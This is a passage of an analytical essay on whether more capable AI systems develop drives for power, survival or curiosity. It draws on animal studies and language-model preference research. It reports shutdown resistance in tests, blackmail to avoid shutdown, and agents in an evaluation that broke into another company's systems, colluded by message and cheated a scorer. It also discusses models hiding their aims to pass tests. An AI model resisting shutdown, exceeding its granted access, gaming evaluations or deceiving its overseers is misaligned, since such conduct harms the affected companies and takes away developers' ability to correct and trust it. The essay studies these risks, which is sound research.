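Reward hacking would bear on option-seeking only if it spread to other behaviour, for example if a model that had learned to exploit its tests also began to resist shutdown. Even then, the model might have taken on a persona, acting in other ways like the sort of character who cheats. To test this, one could train a second copy on the same exploits after telling it that exploiting the tests was part of the exercise. Both copies would receive the same rewards, but the second would have no reason to take on the character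 of a cheat. If only the first resisted shutdown, the persona would be the better explanation. If both resisted, even where staying switched on served no task, a learned goal would become more plausible.

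## Curiosity and ability in animals and people

It is hard to tell whether a trained network has the goal of getting keys or just a habit of collecting them. Psychologists faced much the same problem with animals in the mid-twentieth century. Clark Hull's influential drive theory held that all behaviour comes either from bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. A light that regularly comes on before a meal becomes rewarding itself, and psychologists call it a secondary reinforcer. On this theory, a rat explores because exploring has led it to food.

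### Why psychologists stopped treating curiosity as a learned means

Singh and colleagues summarise the findings that led most psychologists to reject this account of exploration. In 1950, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward, and proposed that they had a separate drive to manipulate things. Other monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating. This last experiment is close to the test with the bowl of food beside the entrance, and the rats behaved like the mouse that values novelty.

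A follower of Hull could reply that the animals had learned to like exploring because it used to lead to food, but two further observations count against this. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned from long experience that it brings food or comfort. And a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the experimenter keeps pairing it with the original reward, whereas the chance to explore keeps its power without such pairing. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded that exploration was increasingly unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, sex or fear of pain. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, add that researchers agreed that exploring helps animals survive but disputed whether each animal learns to value it or inherits the tendency. They think most of the evidence favours inheritance.

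A newborn might look around by reflex, without valuing what it finds. But a reflex would not explain why rats accept electric shocks to reach a new place.

So natural selection can produce agents that value novelty for its own sake, but this doesn't show that the more capable ones value it more. As in the selection model, a drive that every member of a species shares cannot correlate with capability, even if it is essential. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) illustrates this with scurvy. People get scurvy because they eat too little vitamin C and because, unlike most mammals, they have a broken gene for making it. Everyone has the broken gene, so differences in diet explain who gets scurvy, even though both causes are equally necessary.

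### Curiosity and intelligence in people

People differ in curiosity, and psychologists have often measured it alongside intelligence. A common questionnaire measures "need for cognition", the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought, with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity* reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 between this trait and three curiosity questionnaires, so need for cognition is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for curiosity.

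Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, combined earlier studies on need for cognition and a closely related trait. They looked separately at fluid intelligence (skill at reasoning about new problems), crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge) and more basic mental functions. Small studies sometimes report unusually large effects, so the last column gives estimates that correct for this.

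| Ability | Participants | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 25,367 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Crystallized intelligence | 14,651 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| General intelligence | 8,479 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Working memory capacity | 5,921 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Updating working memory | 1,084 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Suppressing distractions and automatic responses | 2,895 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Switching between tasks | 1,727 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

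The first four correlations are well established, but the uncorrected estimates for the last three could be due to chance. Other reviews give similar or slightly higher figures. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability*, found a correlation of 0.28 between need for cognition and general intelligence, according to Schweitzer and colleagues. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites three reviews with correlations of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.25 for openness, a broader personality trait that includes curiosity.

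Curiosity and intelligence are therefore correlated in people, but so weakly that we can infer very little about someone's curiosity from their intelligence. If two traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, someone above average in one has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of being above average in the other. For r = 0.23, that is about 57%. Among people of equal intelligence, the standard deviation of curiosity would be √(1 − r²) times that of the whole population, or 97% of it.

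The relationship between intelligence and openness also seems to hold at the top of the range. With a correlation of 0.25, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence should be half a standard deviation above average in openness. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a combined estimate that gifted people score 0.47 standard deviations higher in openness than other people. This is about what the correlation predicts, so there is no obvious sign that curiosity rises sharply or falls off among the most intelligent people. But studies define giftedness in different ways, and even a very intelligent person is a bounded agent who may still need a drive to explore.

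The reason for the correlation is much less clear. Schweitzer and colleagues discuss two developmental explanations. Curious children may seek out stimulating surroundings that improve their reasoning, or children who reason well may come to enjoy hard problems because they succeed at them. Suppose two people get the same pleasure from solving a puzzle and none from merely trying. One solves eight out of ten and the other solves three. The first will say they enjoy puzzles more, and a questionnaire would record this as a difference in curiosity, even though both value the same thing.

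The studies in the review measured curiosity and ability at about the same time, so they cannot separate the two explanations. A study that followed people over several years supports the first. According to *Mind-Personality Relations from Childhood to Early Adulthood*, Ziegler found that openness positively influenced how fluid intelligence developed between adolescence and early adulthood. The stronger correlation with crystallized intelligence also makes sense if curious people read and learn more, but part of that correlation may come from overlap between the measures. Questionnaires on typical intellectual engagement, the second trait in the review, include questions about reading. Their correlation with crystallized intelligence was 0.35, compared with 0.24 for need for cognition.

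Curious people might also score higher because they try harder on the tests. Schweitzer and colleagues think effort matters less in tests of knowledge, where people either know the answer or do not, and those tests showed the larger correlation. Effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. They also point out that the questionnaires measure what people typically do, whereas intelligence tests measure the best they can do, which may reduce the correlations.

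Traits other than curiosity also correlate with ability. In PsyPost's *Massive psychology study offers an unprecedented look*, Stanek describes less expected links with neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness. So a correlation between a trait and intelligence need not mean that the trait is a generally useful drive. The questionnaires measure an appetite for thinking and learning, so they give little evidence about whether intelligent people care more about power, money or keeping their options open.

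### Exploration and problem-solving in animals

Researchers who compare species usually count published reports of innovations, such as an animal getting food in a way nobody had recorded before. In *Behavioral flexibility*, Louis Lefebvre and colleagues found that, across 17 orders of birds, those with more reported innovations also had larger forebrains for their body size. Researchers have since found similar correlations in primates and carnivores.

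An innovation count mixes curiosity with ability, so such results don't show on their own that cleverer species are more curious. *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin's cockatoos* points out that an animal can solve a new problem by exploring, without planning or understanding cause and effect. A species could score highly because it is clever, because it explores a lot, or both. *Animal and human innovation* notes that linking innovation to cognition through brain size assumes that larger brains improve cognition.

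In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024), Audet, Couture and colleagues measured temperament and ability separately in 203 birds from 15 species. The birds had to get food by pulling, flipping, piercing or dragging part of an apparatus. The researchers also tested how quickly the birds learned which of two colours meant food, how quickly they relearned when the colours swapped, and whether they could resist pecking at food behind a transparent barrier. The team measured shyness by how long a bird took to eat after a person had disturbed it, and fear of novelty by how long it took to eat beside an unfamiliar object.

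Species with larger brains and more technical innovations in the wild solved the food problems in fewer attempts. But a species' average shyness and fear of novelty did not predict its performance on any of the tests. With only 15 species, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and a bird that isn't afraid of a new object may still have no interest in it. Even so, this is the most direct of these comparisons between species, and it provides no evidence that the better problem-solvers were more attracted to novelty.

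Among individual birds, shy ones did worse on the food problems but better at relearning the colours and at self-control. Other studies of individuals also find that the result depends on the task. *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition* reports that goats that scored higher for exploration and sociability did worse at telling images apart and at keeping track of hidden objects. In *Bolder and Brighter?*, a study of wild zebrafish, bolder fish explored sooner and learned faster but remembered less. Zidar, Balogh and colleagues (2018) found in *The relationship between learning speed and personality is age- and task-dependent* that the relationship also changed with age in red junglefowl.

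One common explanation is that exploratory animals trade accuracy for speed. They learn quickly in a new situation but are slow to adjust when the rules change. If so, they will appear more capable in experiments that test only fast learning and less capable in those that test only relearning. Across the tasks in these studies, exploration and ability are not consistently correlated.

Breeding experiments can test whether greater ability leads to more exploration. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, used guppies from lines they had bred for larger or smaller brains. Relative brain size differed by 9%, and the large-brained fish had done better in learning tests. Each fish spent 15 minutes alone in an unfamiliar round tank. Frightened guppies swim fast and straight along the wall, so the researchers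 treated increased turning as a sign of exploration. Large-brained fish calmed down faster and explored more, and the large-brained females spent more time in the exposed centre. In a separate test, large-brained fish released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined.

The experiment by Kotrschal and colleagues comes closest to selecting for capability and then checking whether a drive appears. But they suggest that greater ability changes personality because a fish that understands a new place better can be bold there more safely. On that explanation, the fish explore more because it is safer for them, which does not require them to value novelty more. Other tests also gave different results. When the researchers offered unfamiliar food pellets every day for a week, large-brained fish were slower to start eating them. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in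 female guppies* reports that large-brained females from these lines inspected predators less often and reacted to new objects much as small-brained females did. A general drive for novelty should have appeared in more than one of these tests.

Experimental evidence also suggests that exploring improves learning. In *Self-directed exploration provides a Ncs1-dependent learning bonus*, researchers dimmed the lights in an arena containing new objects, which makes it less threatening to mice. The mice reared up more often, travelled farther through the centre and learned the space better. Being less afraid might have helped them learn even without the extra exploration, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of curiosity. Still, curiosity and ability probably each increase the other, and a correlation between them in animals or people could come from either effect.

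### From evolved animals to trained agents

Evolution worked under a restriction that engineers can often avoid. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that an organism's overall end, surviving long enough to reproduce, operates across generations, while aims such as finding food or keeping warm operate within a lifetime. A rat can't tell how many descendants it will gain by turning left, so evolution could only give it more immediate aims. But an engineer can reward an agent for the task itself, many times during training. This difference matters less when task rewards are rare, which is when engineers usually add curiosity bonuses.

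Animals also inherit their parents' drives but little of what their parents learned. Each young rat has to learn its own surroundings, so curiosity is useful again in every generation. A copy of a trained network, by contrast, starts with everything the original learned, so a developer might need a curiosity bonus only early in training.

Evolution also does not select for general capability as such. Ants thrive with little of it, and *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* lists ostriches, emus and turkeys as birds with poor cognitive skills, yet all three have survived alongside crows. Hamidi and Deacon argue that organisms in different niches cannot be ranked on a single scale. Animals' drives show what helped each species in its own niche, but they are a weaker guide to what would happen if developers selected for success over a very wide range of tasks.

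Heylighen thinks, more generally, that knowledge and values cannot be separated in any evolved mind, and he calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". A bitter taste, for example, is both a dislike and a prediction of illness. Animals' values also determine which few of the countless facts around them they notice, so they do not build a neutral picture of the world before deciding what they want from it. Their eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background.

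A bat's echolocation distinguishes insects from obstacles because bats eat insects. This makes it plausible that a capable organism needs some values, but it does not favour option-seeking ones. An agent that cared only about paperclips would also have a way to tell which facts matter. Even if knowledge and values developed together in every animal, that reflects how animals came to exist and need not apply to a planning program whose reward can be replaced.

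Heylighen agrees that AI systems have a different history. He traces the desire for dominance to competition for scarce resources, and argues that AI systems lack it because people select them for being useful. He even claims that nothing in the learning algorithms would produce a desire for power. But he also describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error behind evolution, in which successful responses become more common. That process could strengthen a tendency to gather resources, as it did with keys in the maze experiments. By this reasoning, a robot that had to find its own electricity throughout its training would be more likely to develop animal-like drives than a chatbot trained to give helpful answers.

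## Power preferences and capability measured across language models

If Heylighen is right that chatbots have no desire for power, more capable language models should value it no more than weaker ones do. A direct test would score many models on both their capability and how much they value power, survival or open options for their own sake. Researchers have made several similar comparisons, but their measures of preference do not separate final goals from means.

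### Power-seeking in text adventures

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They took each model's results on 12 tests of language, reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and rescaled every test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their capability score was the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test results that varies most across models. Among chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

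One of the safety benchmarks, MACHIAVELLI, uses choose-your-own-adventure games to measure how much power an AI player seeks, how much harm it does and how well it plays. Ren and colleagues defined every score so that a higher number meant safer behaviour. Across 26 chat models, the correlation between capability and the power score was −0.46, so more capable models tended to seek more power.

Both sides of the dispute would expect this, because power can help a player achieve many other aims in a story. To tell the two positions apart, the benchmark would need a version of each game in which power was useless.

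The differences between models were also small. Ren and colleagues report few major changes in MACHIAVELLI scores from one model to another. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares how the models rank on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If five models had power scores of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 in order of capability, the correlation would be 1, even though the most capable model sought hardly more power than the least capable. The models are also old, and the strongest were far less capable than current ones.

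### Stated preferences about power

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming Google's chief technology officer, or global poverty falling by 10%. Each question asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, and the model had to answer with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes, because some models favour one letter when they have no clear preference.

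From these answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

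To measure preferences for power, Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much personal power it would give an AI. They scored coercive power, which depends on physical force, separately from other kinds. A model's "power alignment" is the correlation between these scores and the model's utilities across all the outcomes. They also measured "fitness alignment", the tendency to prefer outcomes in which the AI or similar AIs would multiply.

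A third measure, the "corrigibility score", concerned changes to a model's own values. For example, if a model preferred saving a child from a terminal illness to receiving a kayak, the researchers described a future in which it would prefer the kayak and estimated how much the model liked that future. They did this for many pairs of outcomes. The score is the correlation between how much the model likes each reversal and how large the reversal is. A strongly negative score means that the model dislikes large changes to its values more than small ones.

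Mazeika and colleagues then compared these measures with each model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An early version of the paper gave the correlations below. The paper describes tests on 23 models. The intervals show how uncertain each correlation would be if those models were independent.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for non-coercive power | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.65 |
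| Preference for coercive power | −0.52 | −0.77 to −0.14 |
| Preference for multiplying | 0.32 | −0.11 to 0.65 |
| Acceptance of changed values | −0.64 | −0.83 to −0.31 |

The early version described the first result as a slight increase in power-seeking with scale, while a later version says the preference for non-coercive power neither rises nor falls. The interval includes zero, so the data do not show which description is right. Both versions report that more capable models were generally more averse to coercive power, with some exceptions.

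### What the stated preferences measure

Most models had a moderately positive power alignment, but a model can have one even if its preferences don't depend on power. Suppose an asteroid strike and an athlete's new world record each have a power score of 0, while receiving $500,000 and becoming Google's chief technology officer each have a score of 1. A model that assigns the asteroid strike a utility of −2 and the other three outcomes a utility of 0 has a power alignment of 0.58. The correlation is positive only because the disaster gives the model no power. A better measure would compare outcomes that are equally good in other respects.

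Less noisy answers could also produce a trend with capability. If a model answers partly at random, its measured utilities are noisy, and noise weakens their correlation with anything else. The usual correction is

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured utilities that reflects stable preferences. Suppose a weak model and a strong model both have a true power alignment of 0.5. If the weak model's reliability is 0.25 and the strong model's is 0.81, the measured alignments are 0.25 and 0.45. Power-seeking seems to increase with capability, although the two models value power equally. A constant dislike of coercive power would seem to grow in the same way. Noise cannot turn a liking into a dislike, however, so it could explain only changes in strength.

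This matters because reliability probably did increase with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models answered more consistently and were less likely to have cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

The corrigibility result could also partly reflect better understanding. A model has to grasp what a reversal involves before it has reason to dislike large reversals more than small ones. If it also cares about sick children, it should object to becoming an agent that would choose the kayak. Miller and colleagues' paperclip-maker rejects a change of goal for a similar reason, without valuing its own continuity as an end in itself. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

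It is also doubtful that disliking changes to one's own values counts as option-seeking, because an agent that valued open options for their own sake might want to remain free to change its mind. If self-modifying models protected the goals they had inherited, Lumpenspace would even count that as evidence against the selection argument.

Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues concerns means and ends more directly. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points led to a good or bad result with stated probabilities. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not, and then either gets the promotion or burns out. If working hard leads to promotion 70% of the time and not working hard leads to it 20% of the time, and only the promotion has value, then working hard should be worth 0.7 times as much as the promotion, and not working hard 0.2 times as much.

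The more capable a model was, the more closely its utilities for the starting points matched values calculated from their outcomes. The correlation between capability and the size of the mismatch was −0.66 in the early version. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. Capable models therefore seem to value some things at least partly for what they normally lead to. The experiment did not test whether this is also true of power. Researchers could compare how much a model values receiving $500,000 with how much it values receiving $500,000 that it could never spend, lend or give away. A model that wanted money only as a means should be indifferent to the second offer.

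### Choices with consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had models perform the tasks they chose, so that, unlike answers about kayaks, the choices affected what happened to the model. They tested 20 models from ten developers, including GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to measure capability. They did not measure preferences for power or survival, but some of their results are relevant to whether goals and capability are independent.

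In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that do not, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

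If this holds up, capability and preferences are not statistically independent in current language models. An aversion to repetitive work also partly resembles curiosity, since a curious agent soon stops getting reward from a predictable task. But there are other explanations. Wang and colleagues matched the tasks by the number of tokens a model had to produce. A long alphabetical list may offer more chances for mistakes than an equally long list of metaphors, and a model might choose the short list to avoid them. Testing models on tedious tasks that they never get wrong would help rule this out.

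The same researchers told each model it had some free time and gave it tools for running programs, searching the web and reading web pages. Each session lasted at most ten turns. More capable models used the tools more (a correlation of 0.65 with capability) and covered a wider range of topics in a session (0.56). Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

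This looks like curiosity increasing with capability, and no assigned task explains it. However, weaker models often got confused by the tools and stopped early, so they had less opportunity to explore. More capable models also used more of the available turns, which gave them room for more topics. A fairer comparison would use tools that every model could operate and count new topics per turn.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a link between what models say they prefer and how hard they work. According to Wang and colleagues, they tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better performance and found no reliable effect. If a stated preference reflects a final goal, an agent that can work harder to achieve that goal should usually do so. Zhou and Ackerman found this lack of effect across a range of recent models, but cost prevented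 them from testing the latest ones, and they acknowledge that preferences they did not measure might affect behaviour.

### Why a correlation across models can mislead

The intervals in the table are calculated as if each model were independent evidence, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. The appendix to *Utility Engineering* lists 33 models for most of its experiments. They come from only seven developers, and 14 are versions of Qwen and nine are versions of Llama. If the evidence amounted to seven independent models, the interval for coercive power would widen from (−0.77, −0.14) to (−0.91, 0.38), and we could no longer be confident that the correlation was negative.

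Differences between developers can reverse a trend. Suppose one developer's two models score 50 and 60 on a capability test and have power alignments of 0.5 and 0.6. Another developer's models score 80 and 90, with alignments of 0.1 and 0.2. Each developer's more capable model values power more, but the correlation across all four models is −0.84, because the developer with the stronger models also trains them to value power less.

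Researchers can check for this by leaving out one developer at a time. When Wang and colleagues did so, the correlation between capability and tedium aversion weakened most without the Gemini models, to 0.49. Researchers could also compare models of different sizes that had the same training. The two OLMo models tested by Alparslan and colleagues come close to this. The larger one showed instrumental behaviour more often than the smaller one, both on release and after learning from examples. Two models are only weak evidence, but this difference is in the opposite direction from the fall in coercive power alignment.

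Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as capability increases, which is convergence in Cooper's terms. For each model, they calculated how much utilities varied among that model and the four closest to it in MMLU score. The early version of their paper reported a correlation of −0.98 between this variation and capability. However, neighbouring points on the graph share most of their models, so chance differences partly average out and the trend looks smoother than it would with separate groups. Capable models' preferences would also look more alike if those models answered less randomly.

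Safety training may explain more than any of these problems, because developers have changed it at the same time as capability. Statisticians can adjust for a third variable with a partial correlation. If c is capability, p is the preference for power and s is the amount of safety training, then

r_cp, adjusted for s = (r_cp − r_cs · r_ps) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_ps²))

Suppose capability correlates at −0.5 with the preference for power and at 0.8 with safety training, and safety training correlates at −0.7 with the preference for power. After adjusting for safety training, the correlation between capability and the preference for power is (−0.5 + 0.56)/0.43, or about 0.14. More capable models would value power slightly more than weaker models with the same safety training, even though they valued it less overall.

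Nobody can do this calculation for the real models, because developers do not publish a comparable measure of safety training. Testing models before they receive such training is a partial substitute. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, and report that their results generally did not change much. Wang and colleagues had no base models and list this as a limitation. Outsiders also mostly test released models, and developers sometimes withdraw or delay models that behave badly.

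The role a model is asked to play can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the questions were translated into six other languages, the punctuation was changed and the options were relabelled, but that preferences changed considerably with the role. When a model answered as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the two sets of preferences had a correlation of 0.98. For Sanders and Donald Trump, the correlation was 0.13. A power alignment may therefore reflect the character the model is playing. Many of the outcomes in the questions, such as receiving a horse or a furnished apartment, make more sense for a person than for a language model.

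Individual words can also influence the answers. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor* analysed what 22 models reported about changes to their own traits. Words such as "deceptive" sound bad whatever they refer to, and adjusting for this reduced the apparent preference for safe traits by 30–70% in most models and reversed it in Grok models. Words such as "coercion" or "control" in a question could affect answers in a similar way. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose. Psychologists also find such a gap in people.

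More capable models may recognise that they are being tested and give the answer they think researchers want. Suppose every model chooses power 60% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 20% of the time when it does. If weak models recognise 10% of tests and strong models recognise 75%, weak models will choose power 56% of the time and strong models 30%. Capability then seems to reduce the desire for power, although all the models behave identically in real situations.

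Wang and colleagues think this is a smaller problem for their study, since it is not obvious whether a model "should" prefer metaphors to alphabetical lists. That defence doesn't work for questions about coercive power, where the approved answer is clear. A reader commenting on *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about an experiment on whether preferences affect behaviour, suggested that the models could tell the scenarios were fake. One of the researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change what the models did, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. This is a reasonable check, though a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

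### Shutdown tests and the Hugging Face incident

Tests of behaviour avoid some of the problems with stated preferences. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), researchers gave models a task and a mechanism that would shut them down. Models differed greatly in how often they interfered with the mechanism, and some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed not to.

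An unclear instruction can't easily explain a rate that high. Still, the results don't fit a simple drive for survival well, because the rates changed with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A model that valued staying switched on for its own sake should resist wherever the instruction appears, unless the instruction outweighs that goal. Schlatter et al. connect the resistance to unfinished tasks. Experimenters could test this by telling the model that another copy will finish the work after the shutdown. A model that resists only to complete its task should then stop resisting, whereas one with a drive for survival should continue.

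Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall earlier experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. They add cases of sabotaged code, assistance with fraud, mislabelling and coaching of whistleblowers. These cases show that frontier models can behave badly in staged situations. To find a correlation with capability, researchers would also have to test many weaker models in the same situations and account for those models being less able to carry out a plan.

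An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside a staged scenario. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

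METR judged that when the agents gained access they were not supposed to have, they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept results they had obtained by cheating. On this account, they used access to other systems to get a better score. If they had been driven by a desire for control, we would expect them to seek access unrelated to the evaluation, or to keep trying to hold on to access after it stopped helping.

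The judgement about motive depends partly on records of what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The records may also leave out some of what influenced the agents. The 700 attackers are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, since they communicated with one another and all worked in one developer's evaluation. The investigation did not compare the attackers with less capable agents in the same position. A safer version of that comparison would use simulated systems and explain the scorer fully to half the agents at the start. Those agents should have little reason to seek access if the only motive for seeking it is to learn how the scorer works.

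## What competition between AI developers has favoured

Competition can spread a trait that nobody chose, even one that few customers would want, such as a willingness to break into another company's systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that rivalry between companies and between armies will do this. He expects organisations that hand more decisions to effective agents to beat those that hold back, so which agents spread may depend more on competitive success than on anyone's safety plans. Because natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, he expects the most influential agents to be selfish.

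Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs has more cubs of its own, though it need not be trying to. His conclusion could therefore be true even if no AI valued power or survival for its own sake.

He suggests several ways competition could favour such behaviour. An agent with more influence and resources does its creator's work better, so people adopt it. An agent tightly integrated into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. In all three cases, a purely instrumental interest in power or survival would help the agent as much as a built-in drive would.

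### Variation, inheritance and success

Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

AI models clearly vary in skill and price, but the argument about drives depends on variation in their final goals. Hendrycks expects customers to give their agents different aims and restrictions. Most of these will be instructions, which customers can change at any time.

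Inheritance is more complicated. A company that sells access to a model runs many identical copies of one network, so there are no differences among them to select until the company makes a new version. Developers reuse architectures, data and training environments, and Hendrycks counts this as inheritance because new versions need only resemble earlier ones to some degree. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is a poor match for the gradual evolution of animals because developers also borrow from rivals and replace whole designs at once.

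Retraining matters more for goals than for skills. In the earlier selection model, one round raised the share of agents with a drive from 10% to about 22%, because copies kept the goals of their originals. If developers then trained the drive out of 60% of the copies, the share would fall to under 9%. Developers try to preserve a model's skills and can try to remove its unwanted goals, so skills should pass to the next version more reliably than unwanted goals do, if developers can detect those goals.

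AI developers compete most clearly on results and cost. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. By then, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken the earlier GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a general index of capability and launched at a lower price. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. It cost $4.00 per task, down from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. A drive will spread in this market if it raises scores or lowers costs, or if it accompanies something else that does.

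### Breeding by developers and customers

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that we can predict which traits will spread only if we know who controls reproduction, and that people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

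In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They think some current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that these agents reproduce only if they do well on coding tests that people chose.

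Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will end up with the same selfish character. This is a good reply for traits that only some breeders want, but a weaker one for traits that are useful to nearly all of them. Breeders of sheepdogs and greyhounds want different animals, for example, but both select for health. Option-seeking is likewise supposed to help with almost any task.

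Developers, like breeders, can select only on what they observe. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that tests of outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures, and that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability adds to the danger. Suppose a developer's old model finishes 60 of 100 test jobs and exceeds its authority in 2, while a new one finishes 75 and exceeds its authority in 10. The developer considers each violation as bad as five unfinished jobs. The new model finishes 15 more jobs, but its 8 extra violations are as bad as 40 unfinished ones, so the developer keeps the old model. If the tests catch only a quarter of each model's violations, the developer sees only 2 extra violations, which are as bad as 10 unfinished jobs, and releases the new model.

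A model might hide its aims to pass the tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model which deceives people to survive must already care about surviving, so the deception can't explain where that goal came from. But the goal could arise by accident in training and then persist because nobody detected it. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, though they would not call the process Darwinian unless selfishness built up over many generations. Boudry adds that laboratories retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour, so detected deception is a disadvantage.

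All of them agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. An ecosystem scenario requires that ability, but the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, and compete over many generations. Continuing to run and acquiring computing power would then directly increase the number of copies, whether or not the copies helped any customer.

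### Simulated populations of language models

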